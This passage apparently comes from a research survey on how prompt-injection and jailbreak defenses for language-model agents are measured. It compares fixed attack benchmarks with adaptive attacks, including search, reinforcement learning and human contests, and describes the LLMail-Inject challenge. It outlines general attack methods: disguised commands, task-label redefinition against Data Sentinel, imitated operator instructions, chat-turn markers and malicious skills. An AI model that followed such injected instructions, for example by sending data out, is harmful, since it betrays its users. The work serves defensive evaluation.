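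In a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject contestants, 69% disguised the text, compared with 5% in the researcher-written benchmarks, and 67% applied social pressure, compared with 29%. These percentages come from a single contest, and because most submissions failed, they describe what people tried against a defended system rather than what worked.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack is split over several inputs, and whether it alters the agent's memory. Of the 144 possible combinations of two properties, 19 appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they examined, and 15 of those 19 were among the 36 combinations of less common properties. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its coverage. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct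 emails, but Chang and colleagues label it by its four scenarios, because those determine what the attacker wants. The attackers varied their wording inventively, but they all wanted the assistant to send an email.

### What fixed sets do well

A fixed attack set allows like-for-like comparisons between models because every model faces the same attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on the same four AgentDojo environments and judged them all by the same rules. An adaptive attacker would have produced a different set of attacks for each model, so a difference between two models' scores could reflect how well the search for attacks happened to go on each.

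Fixed sets are also inexpensive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* measured fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but ran its adaptive attacks on only 40, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. Those 40 came from cases already known to be vulnerable, so part of the gap the paper reports between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the choice of cases.

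Developers who use a fixed set to check for regressions should look at individual results as well as the total. The success rate could stay at 5% after an update even though ten attacks have started to work, if ten others have stopped working.

Old attacks are still worth testing. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that several templates that had been public since at least 2023 were among the 20 most effective in its tests. These 20 succeeded in 5% to 15% of all runs when altered versions were included, and in up to 30% of runs in their original form. An attacker needs no skill to copy such templates, so a system that fails against them has a problem however well it scores against cleverer attacks.

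### Reasons a low score can mislead

The developers of several defenses built their training examples from a handful of templates, often the same kinds that benchmarks use. A filter or model trained on these examples can learn to recognize the templates without learning to ignore outside instructions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* gives the example of a filter that had learned to spot commands. An automated search got past it by turning the command into a noun phrase in a sentence about a team meeting.

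Contamination is worse, because the defense has trained on the test items themselves. Outsiders can rarely check for this, since companies seldom publish their training data. Contamination can also happen by accident. Abdelnabi and colleagues released about 29,000 LLMail-Inject emails that triggered the email tool, and they recommend these for training filters. For stress-testing new defenses, they recommend about 3,000 emails that triggered the tool and also evaded the existing defenses, which by these definitions are among the 29,000. A developer who follows both recommendations without removing the overlap will test the filter on emails it was trained on.

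A benchmark is saturated when attack success rates are so close to zero that it can no longer separate good defenses from bad ones. According to figures cited by Abdelnabi and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on several agent benchmarks, which is about one successful attack on a set the size of AgentDojo.

A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If no attack succeeds in n independent tests, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. For 629 tests, that limit is 0.5%. If the shared templates make those tests only as informative as 20 independent ones, the limit is about 14%.

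Selecting attacks because they worked on an earlier model also distorts scores. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks work on each of two models, and the two sets of 100 are unrelated. A benchmark made of the 100 attacks that worked on the first model will give that model an ASR of 100% and the second an ASR of about 10%, although they are equally robust. Real models share some weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it still makes a new model look more robust than it is when the attacks were selected for working on an older one.

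Old attacks may contain details that fit only the old model. The strongest attack wording in AgentDojo includes the model's name. On GPT-4o, a version that used only "the model" succeeded in 45.8% of tests, and one that used the name Claude succeeded in 23.7%. A benchmark whose attacks address every model as GPT-4 would probably understate how easily attackers could manipulate the others.

Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a defense. *Render Before Reading* (2026) evaluates a defense that converts text to images before the model reads it. A coding agent proposed more than 30 attack templates, and the researchers kept the seven that most consistently triggered unauthorized tool calls on the tested models. Testing with strong attacks makes sense because weak ones would make any defense look effective. But if the search ran on undefended models, the templates were chosen for success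 against those models and were not adapted to the image conversion. The selection then raises the attack success rate more without the defense than with it.

### LLMail-Inject's attacks on other models

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether low scores on template benchmarks carry over to attacks written by people. They took emails that participants in the LLMail-Inject challenge had written to attack an assistant running on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, and replayed them on four models that the challenge had not used. For comparison, they cited template-benchmark scores from other evaluations.

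| Model | ASR on replayed LLMail-Inject emails | ASR on template benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 20% on AgentDojo, 22% on WASP |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | None cited |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% | Below 5% on AgentDojo and on SEP, a test of whether models separate instructions from data |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% on agent benchmarks |

The replay figures count any unauthorized tool call as a success, but the challenge also required the correct address and content. In the first phase, only about 59% of the submissions that triggered the tool got both right, so the replay figures would be lower under the challenge's full rules.

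Abdelnabi and colleagues say that when they replayed attacks on detectors, they used the emails that had triggered the tool during the challenge. For the replay on models, they refer only to the LLMail-Inject dataset. They are very unlikely to have used all of it, because 58% of the replayed emails worked on GPT-4o, while only about 11% of first-phase submissions had triggered the tool on the original models. The replayed emails had most likely already worked on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini.

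If so, 58% is the share of previously successful attacks that also work on GPT-4o. The chance that a typical contestant's email would work must be much lower. The replay also differs from AgentDojo and WASP in task, attacker goal and success criterion, so human wording may not explain the whole gap between the columns. Still, GPT-5's rate is more than a hundred times higher in the replay, even though nobody had adapted the emails to it. Whatever explains the gap, a near-zero score on template benchmarks did not mean that GPT-5 could resist prompt injection in an email assistant.

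The ranking of the four models is harder to interpret. Emails written for GPT-4o-mini may work well on GPT-4o because the two models are related. Successful teams also often inserted special markers that separate chat turns, and these may not work as separators for a model that uses a different format. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and Meta SecAlign could come from such mismatches rather than from better resistance.

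### New tasks and newly written attacks

The attack emails also worked outside the email assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the role of a coding agent that analyzes data files and can send alerts by email. They put the emails, unchanged, into a file and asked the agent to summarize the patterns in it. The agent made the unauthorized call in 37% of cases. They then had a language model rewrite successful attacks for other goals. These got GPT-4o to upload a file to an attacker's server in 28% of cases and to delete calendar entries in 45%.

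These experiments show that the methods behind the emails can work on more than one assistant, but the experiments covered only one model and three simple tasks. The differences between 28%, 37% and 45% are hard to explain because the goal, the tool and the quality of the rewriting all changed at once.

Replay can only use existing attacks, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also generated new ones. GPT-5.4 read successful second-phase emails in batches of ten and revised a list of techniques after each batch. The final list had 12 families, including impersonation of authority, forged summaries, and orders disguised as part of the user's task. GPT-5.4 then used the list to write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 (18%) triggered an unauthorized tool call on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2.

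The scores for the transferred and generated attacks don't show the most that an adapting attacker could achieve, because nobody revised the attacks after seeing how the target responded. An adapting attacker would study the 10 emails that worked on GPT-5.2, write variations of them, and drop the other 490. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the 18% and 2% measure whether the techniques can be reused rather than how vulnerable the models are. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against Meta SecAlign with an automated search, which suggests how far above a replay score an adapting attacker can get, although they used a different benchmark.

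The 2% is also a rate per attack, so someone who can send many emails would be more likely to succeed at least once, even without adapting. Researchers can estimate this advantage from a fixed set by counting the tasks that at least one of its attacks breaks. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by scoring the best of their four wordings for each test. The result is still only a lower limit on what attackers can do.

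### Near-duplicates, and how to split a collection

A developer who trains a filter on part of a collection and tests it on the rest needs the two parts to be independent. In contest data they usually aren't, because participants improve an email by making small changes and resubmitting it. Suppose a team submits 50 versions of one email. A random split that puts 80% of the data into training will place about 40 versions there and 10 in the test. The filter can then catch those 10 by their similarity to the 40 it trained on, so its recall will be weak evidence of how well it catches new attacks.

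LLMail-Inject contains many families of near-duplicate emails. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted its emails into 500 groups by wording, the 20 largest groups held between 1,000 and 3,000 emails each. A different grouping method left 92,615 emails outside any group, so the collection is also varied. Damianakis and Psounis kept LLMail-Inject separate when they counted how common each technique is, because its near-duplicates would have dominated the totals.

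Generated test items can have the same weakness. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini generated 801 of the 2,070 test injections by paraphrasing each real example three times. The paper warns that these items may be less varied than real attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting LLMail-Inject by team and by phase, and they released anonymous team numbers and timestamps for this purpose. In a split by team, each team's emails are either all in the training set or all in the test set, so the filter never trains on an earlier draft of a test email. The filter's recall then estimates the share of attacks it would catch from new people attacking the same defenses.

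In a split by phase, the filter is trained on first-phase emails and tested on second-phase ones. This is closer to the situation of a company, which has last year's attacks and needs to stop next year's. The second phase's blocklist also kept out many near-duplicates of first-phase attacks. However, the defenses and some of the attackers changed between phases, so a drop in recall could have several causes. Because some teams took part in both phases, a developer can combine the splits and test only on second-phase emails from new teams, though this makes the test set smaller.

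Neither split removes all leakage, because different teams read the same public advice and write similar emails. A developer can estimate how much near-duplicates matter by comparing recall on a random split with recall on a split by team. If recall is 98% on the random split and 80% on the split by team, much of the apparent skill was probably recognition of emails similar to those in the training set.

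Testing on a separate benchmark doesn't guarantee independence either, because benchmarks reuse one another's material. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 distinct templates from researcher-written sources, but their counts for the individual sources add up to 5,222. At least 559 of those entries must be repeats, so a filter trained on one source may have been trained on some of the templates in another.

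## Experiments that adapt the attack to an unchanged defense

To learn what an attacker can achieve by revising an attack, researchers keep the defense fixed. They first did this systematically with image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Many proposed defenses did well in their developers' own tests but failed when someone else attacked them.

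Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten of the methods they examined for detecting altered images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which attackers use to work out how each small change to the image shifts the classifier's output. A defense can do this without removing the classifier's mistakes, for example by adding a processing step that has no useful derivative. The researchers worked around such steps and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defenses they studied, whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

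With images, a short program that follows the gradient finds better attacks than any person could, but text is much harder to search. One standard gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers of language-model defenses therefore mostly tested against fixed attack sets or ran a generic attack with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what researchers on image classifiers were doing ten years earlier, and in October 2025 they reported the results of adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses.

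### Twelve defenses and four families of attack

The twelve defenses tested fall into four types. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds wording that an optimizer has tuned against jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, the first against jailbreaks and the other two against injections. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

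All of the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it did, selects the best candidates and updates its method for the next round. The four families differ in who or what does the proposing:

- A gradient attack computes which token to swap next. The researchers used it only on RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. The model writes a candidate, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
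- A search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on them, a second model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the pool keeps strong candidates that differ from one another. Each test case allowed up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers wrote injections in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final output. The gradient attack needs the weights. The reinforcement-learning attack used a score based on the probability of the answer the attacker wanted, and a deployed product wouldn't normally reveal that probability. The search attack used the system's outputs and the filters' confidence scores. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed,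 and they did not change the defense.

### Results by type of defense

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of the cases tested against RPO and in all of those tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. In the StruQ test, the attacker only had to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of the user's answer, and most successful attempts did this by imitating instructions from the system's operator.

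Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the model fails to repeat the key, the data probably contained an instruction that it followed instead. The developers had trained the detector against attacks meant to fool it, and they reported that it missed almost none. The new attack got past it by redefining the labels of the task the model was already doing, so that a request to judge the mood of a text became a spam check. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The attacker made almost no progress early in training, found a few partly successful texts midway, and then improved rapidly, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that Data Sentinel was strong.

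For the other defenses against injection, the researchers ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace environments. The table compares this attack with one of AgentDojo's fixed templates. The last column shows the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed on the full benchmark.

| Defense | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
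|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defense, so a developer testing only with that template could not have learned anything about these defenses on that model. The search, by contrast, succeeded in three quarters of cases with no defense.

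In their summary of the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for adapted ones. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The search reached 99% against that combination. Adapted attacks reached 95% or more on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

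The paper concludes that defenses of this type add nothing to the robustness of the undefended model. The results for Gemini support this, but those for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in a sample of 80 cases. But the search varies a lot from run to run, and each figure comes from a single run per case. The researchers expect that several runs in parallel would raise the rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

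PIGuard held up best among the filters, with an attack success rate of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 49% and 64% on the other models. It also cut the share of user tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its protection probably came from blocking harmless data. PromptGuard interfered little with either users or attackers. MELON, which compares the model's tool calls in two runs, stopped the fixed template completely on Gemini, but the search succeeded against it in 89% of cases. On Llama 3.3 70B, giving the search information about how MELON works raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

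Some defenses slowed attacks even where they didn't prevent them. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first working injection against Llama 3.3 70B, and 37 against Meta SecAlign, a version of that model with extra training. The success rates were 100% and 96%, respectively. The delay could matter to a company that suspends senders after a few suspicious emails, but it would matter little to one that doesn't limit attempts.

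### What people found that the search did not

In the contest, participants tried to plant injections in AgentDojo tasks across 40 challenges, with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text in a browser and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not see. But the organizers hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defense was running, so participants could adapt to what they saw but couldn't study a defense's design.

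Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The researchers had results from both the contest and the search for 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the people, because a combination counted as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search had one run of up to 800 queries, with no restarts. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search did, and the other two broke fewer. So the contest showed that every one of these systems had a weakness that a person could find, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person would outperform the search.

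The share of submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked when there was no defense and 43.7% worked against Spotlighting. For PromptGuard on the same model, the rates were 9.3% without the filter and 23.8% with it. A likely explanation is that the organizers gave more points for shorter attacks, so participants who had found a working text kept submitting shortened versions of it. Participants also varied widely in skill, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly. One person who broke a defense early could therefore raise its ASR per submission, even if the defense didn't help attackers.

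### Three figures for Meta SecAlign

The results for Meta SecAlign show how far apart measurements of one defense can be.

| ASR | Attack | What the percentage counts | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fixed AgentDojo templates, in the developers' own test | Test cases | Office tasks with tools |
| 32% | LLMail-Inject emails, replayed unchanged | Emails that cause any unauthorized tool call | Summarizing email |
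| 96% | Search adapted to Meta SecAlign | Test cases broken at least once in up to 800 queries | 80 AgentDojo cases |

The three rows come from different experiments, so the differences between them don't reflect attacker strength alone. The middle row uses another task and another definition of success, and its emails had most likely been selected because they worked on other models. The first and third rows both use AgentDojo, but different teams ran them on different sets of cases. Nasr and colleagues also ran a fixed template on Meta SecAlign, and it succeeded in 5% of cases. The 5% and 96% they measured are closer to a fair comparison than 2% and 96%.

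Even this pair compares one try with as many as 800. In the cases it broke, the search needed a median of 37 queries. A constant chance of just under 2% per query would produce the same median, so an ASR that counted every query could be no higher for the adapted attack than for the fixed one. The chance isn't constant, because the search learns as it goes. Sending the same template 800 times would probably achieve much less, since the text would never change, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. The gap between 5% and 96% therefore reflects both the number of tries and the adaptation, in unknown proportions.

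A fourth result shows that adaptive attacks don't always come close to 96%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested Meta SecAlign's method on two much smaller models. Six adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 12.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, though the strongest attack on each model would have a higher rate. The average on Llama 3.1 8B was only 14.2% even with no defense, perhaps because the model often failed to carry out what the attacker asked.

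### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

Experiments published in 2026 compare fixed and adaptive attacks within one study, which removes some of these differences. Several remain and affect the size of the gap.

The cleanest comparison involves agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill can make the agent leak data or skip an approval while doing what the user asked. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill. SkillSonar has the agent check each sensitive action against the user's task and then proceed, change its plan or ask for confirmation.

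The main test used attacks written before the guard was final. With the model GLM-5, the guard lowered the attack success rate from 48.2% to 10.4% for the kinds of attack used to develop it, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for other kinds. The automated attacker was then restarted and refined its skills three times against the finished guard. Its new attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases, compared with 45.1% for the same attacker with the same settings and number of refinements but no guard.

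So the guard blocked roughly four fifths of successful attacks in the main test and about half once the attacker could respond. The fixed attacks overstated the guard's protection, but it still provided real protection against an attacker with three refinements. Its effect varied by type of attack. The guard reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for skills that misstate what they do or what the task requires.

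The baseline in the main test also shows why the attacks need to be rerun without the defense. Yang and colleagues had kept only attacks that worked at least once while they were building the collection, but only about half succeeded when rerun on the unguarded agent. If they had assumed a baseline of 100%, they would have credited the guard with stopping attacks that fail without it.

#### When the test cases differ

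The gap reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* is harder to interpret. For each defense, the paper takes the highest success rate of any fixed attack and the highest of any adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates average 21.7% across defenses for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average is 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

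The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases alone could raise the adaptive rate. Taking the highest of several rates adds to the problem, since a rate based on 40 cases varies more by chance. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases and reporting the results separately would take little computing time and show how much of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

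The paper's own defense, RETA, trains a model to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The six adaptive attacks had an average ASR of 2.9% against RETA on Qwen3-4B, or 7 successes in 240 runs. The strongest attack, an evolutionary search, succeeded in 3 of 40 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for that attack could plausibly be as high as 20%.

The attackers also may not have been very strong. All 40 cases were known to be vulnerable without a defense, yet the six adaptive attacks broke only 32% of them on average against the undefended model. The evolutionary search broke 57.5%. RETA clearly improved on the undefended model under equal conditions, but attackers that missed many known weaknesses in that model may have missed some in the defended one too.

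#### When the attempts differ

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1. The defense was whatever protection the models had when queried by outsiders. The study used 7,826 harmful requests. Its fixed attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, such as with an encoding or a role-play frame, for 46,956 attempts per model. Its main adaptive attack was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the others over up to three steps.

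The fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while the tree search succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%. The adaptive rate on Opus 4.8 is about 50 times the fixed one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the fixed test made six separately counted attempts per request, while a whole tree search counted as one attempt. The 80 successes of the fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1%, while the tree search succeeded on 667. Counted by request, the adaptive attack was at least eight times as successful on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as successful on Fable 5.

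Not all of that advantage came from learning. The study's breakdown by step lists 477 tree-search successes on Fable 5, more than the 393 it counts as confirmed, and 247 of the 477 came at the first step. In the usual form of this method, the attacking model has not seen a reply from the target before that step. If that was true here, about half of the successes came from rewriting each request individually, and feedback contributed only to the other half.

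A persuasion attack in the same study, which rewrites each request once and gets no feedback, supports the same conclusion for one model. It succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, close to the tree search's 8.8%, but in only 3.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the differences between target models may partly reflect the attackers. Even so, a benchmark that contains only standard disguises can miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit on the first try.

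### Training with and without an attacker

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson for training from the work on image classifiers, where models trained on a fixed collection of altered images didn't resist new ones. Training made models meaningfully robust only when an attacker kept generating new images against the current version of the model, and then only against the kind of attack used in training.

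RETA found that adding an automated attacker isn't enough for language models. An early experiment trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, which had settled on two ways of phrasing its injections because it gained nothing by exploring others once those worked. The trained model resisted the attacks it was trained on, but its ASR on a kind of attack left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

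They then rewarded the attacker for using strategies that its earlier successes didn't explain. A language model summarized the strategy behind each injection, and an algorithm compared the summary with a growing list of known strategies. The evolutionary search, run on the same 40 cases each time, gives a rough measure of what each part contributed:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | ASR of the evolutionary search |
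|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Fixed attacks only | 50.0% |
| Varied attacks from the automated attacker | 17.5% |
| Varied attacks, plus reasoning about the user's task (RETA) | 7.5% |

The search succeeded in 23, 20, 7 and 3 of the 40 cases. The drop from fixed to varied attacks is large enough to take seriously, but the last drop, from 7 to 3, is much less convincing. RETA's attacker targeted the undefended model rather than the one being trained, so the defense didn't face attacks aimed at its own current weaknesses until the final test. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

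Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a model without using an attacker and got mixed results. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added, and trained it to treat both the same way. One version trains the model to write the same output for both. The other, activation consistency training, trains the model so that its internal state just before answering the injected prompt matches its state for the clean prompt.

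The adaptive test used a separate attacking model trained against each defended model. An attack succeeded if the response began with a particular word, which a program can check exactly. These attackers broke undefended models almost every time. On Gemma-4-E4B, both training methods had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but neither was robust to the adaptive attacker. On the other four models, at least one method considerably reduced the attacker's success rate. Matching internal states worked better than matching outputs on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, where output matching was more robust but damaged performance on ordinary tasks.

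On GPT-OSS-20B, output matching did better than matching internal states against fixed attacks but worse against adaptive ones. Output matching let through 4.4% of fixed attacks on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for matching internal states. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. A developer who chose between them using the fixed test would have picked the defense that did worse against an attacker who responds. The two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks, one made of classification tasks and the other of general instructions, so the change of task may have contributed to the reversal. However, Shah and colleagues report that output matching was generally ahead on the fixed tests for this model, so the change of task is less likely to explain the whole reversal.

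### Budgets, graders and repeatability

Critics of adaptive evaluations can object that the attackers get far more resources than the defense's developers planned for, and that any defense will fail against enough effort. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. This is a fair answer for a defense that claims to stop injections in general, but someone deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. Reporting success at 10, 100 and 800 queries would answer both questions. Most of the searches leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the largest budget made less difference than it might seem.

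A second objection is that if the tester designs a new attack for each defense, one defense may rank higher simply because its attacker was less inventive. The paper acknowledges this and warns against comparing its figures across defenses, which it tested on different benchmarks. Comparisons are fairer when the tester uses one attack procedure with a fixed budget and starts it afresh against each defense. Shah and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both did roughly this. Such comparisons are still somewhat unfair, since a single procedure may suit one defense better than another.

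Rankings can also mislead when a model avoids attacks by not answering. In the two attack families that Franco used on all three models, Fable 5 replied to 56% of the prompts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among prompts that got a reply, the tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Whether not answering should count as robustness depends on the use. It prevents the harm, but a model that often fails to answer may also leave legitimate requests unanswered.

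Automated attackers sometimes exploit the grader. In an early test on StruQ, the attacker could choose both the phrase the model was supposed to output and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues then checked all of their reported attacks by hand. AgentDojo's programmed graders are harder to fool, but they also made mistakes in the human contest, and the organizers used human judges to settle appeals.

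Such errors can be large when another language model does the grading. Franco had five models from different companies review every success flagged by the attack's own scorer, and counted a success only if at least four agreed. For one iterative attack on Opus 4.8, the panel upheld 15.5% of the flagged successes, so the reported rate would have been more than six times as high without the panel. The review couldn't recover harmful replies that the scorer had missed, and no person has checked the results on a large scale.

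Poor repeatability is the hardest objection to answer. The reinforcement-learning attacker in the twelve-defense study was a closed model without safety training, which outsiders can't obtain. Nobody can repeat the contest with the same 500 people, and companies change or withdraw the models that such studies test. Anyone can still verify a successful attack by running the recorded text again, if the defended system remains available. But when a developer reports that an adaptive attacker found nothing, other researchers often can't tell whether they would have found nothing too.

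Two position papers from 2025 discuss what to do about this. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) argues that research on language models has taken on problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to measure than the old ones about images. Researchers made slow progress even on small changes to images, where everyone agreed on what counted as an attack. With jailbreaks, people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues) proposes splitting the problem into smaller parts that different teams can measure in the same way and compare.

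Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, think that testing language models has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for one system. They ask developers to make it easy for other people to attack their defenses. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one with Rando, so the two groups largely agree on what is wrong. They differ mainly on whether researchers should narrow the problem until they can measure it well, or accept messy measurements of the problem users have.

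Simple objectives seem better for comparing training methods. In the test by Shah and colleagues, a program looks for one word, so the result is unambiguous, and another team could repeat the test on the same open models. But a model that never outputs the forbidden word may still forward a confidential file when an email presents this as routine work. A company about to connect a model to its inboxes would learn more from having a few skilled people try to steal a file from that exact system, even if nobody could repeat the exercise.

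## LLMail-Inject: a challenge that updated its defenses between phases

LLMail-Inject came close to that kind of exercise. Several hundred people tried to make an email assistant send messages its user had not asked for. Researchers from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and ISTA, a research institute in Austria, built a simulated inbox around two real language models. They ran the first phase from December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025, strengthened the defenses, and ran the second from March 13 to April 17, 2025. Abdelnabi and colleagues published the results in June 2025 and later revised them. Some figures differ between the two versions, and this report uses the revised ones.

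### One email's route through the system

To enter, a team wrote the subject and body of a single email and chose which version of the assistant to attack. Under Microsoft's published rules, the email then had to be retrieved from the inbox, avoid detection, and cause the assistant to make the tool call with the right address and content.

The organizers set up four scenarios, which varied the first and last hurdles.

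| Scenario | What the user asks for | How the attacker's email reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two most recent emails | Automatically |
| 2 | A summary of the ten most recent emails | Automatically |
| 3 | An answer to a question about some topic | Only if a search component selects it, among ten emails |
| 4 | The same kind of question, but the attacker wants sensitive data from the inbox | Only if a search component selects it, among ten emails |

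In scenarios 3 and 4, the search component had to retrieve the attacker's email, so attackers used part of the text to make it look relevant to the user's question. Scenario 4 also required the model to find a piece of information in the user's data and copy it into the outgoing message.

The organizers paired each scenario with five defense settings. Four of them used a single defense:

- Spotlighting marks outside data, and MSRC lists three ways to do this: putting delimiters around the data, encoding it, or placing a special token before every token in it.
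- Prompt Shields is a trained classifier that reads the text and flags likely injections.
- The LLM judge does the same job with a general language model that has instructions to look for attacks.
- TaskTracker looks at a model's internal activations instead of the text. It records them once when the model has received the user's request and again when the model has processed the emails. A simple linear classifier then checks whether the difference between the two suggests that the model has drifted to another task.

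The fifth setting combined all four defenses, so a single email had to get past every one of them. Spotlighting only changes what the model receives and never flags anything, which means an email sent to a Spotlighting-only version automatically met the requirement to avoid detection.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, whose weights are public, or GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritize instructions from developers and users over instructions in outside data, so it had some built-in protection in every defense setting. Four scenarios, five defense settings and two models give 40 combinations. Each combination is a "level" in Microsoft's rules, but the term "sub-level" avoids confusion with the four scenarios.

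All 40 sub-levels had a defense, so the contest can show which defenses attackers found harder, but not how much any of them improved on an unprotected assistant. The closest to a baseline is Phi-3 with Spotlighting alone.

### What participants knew and could see

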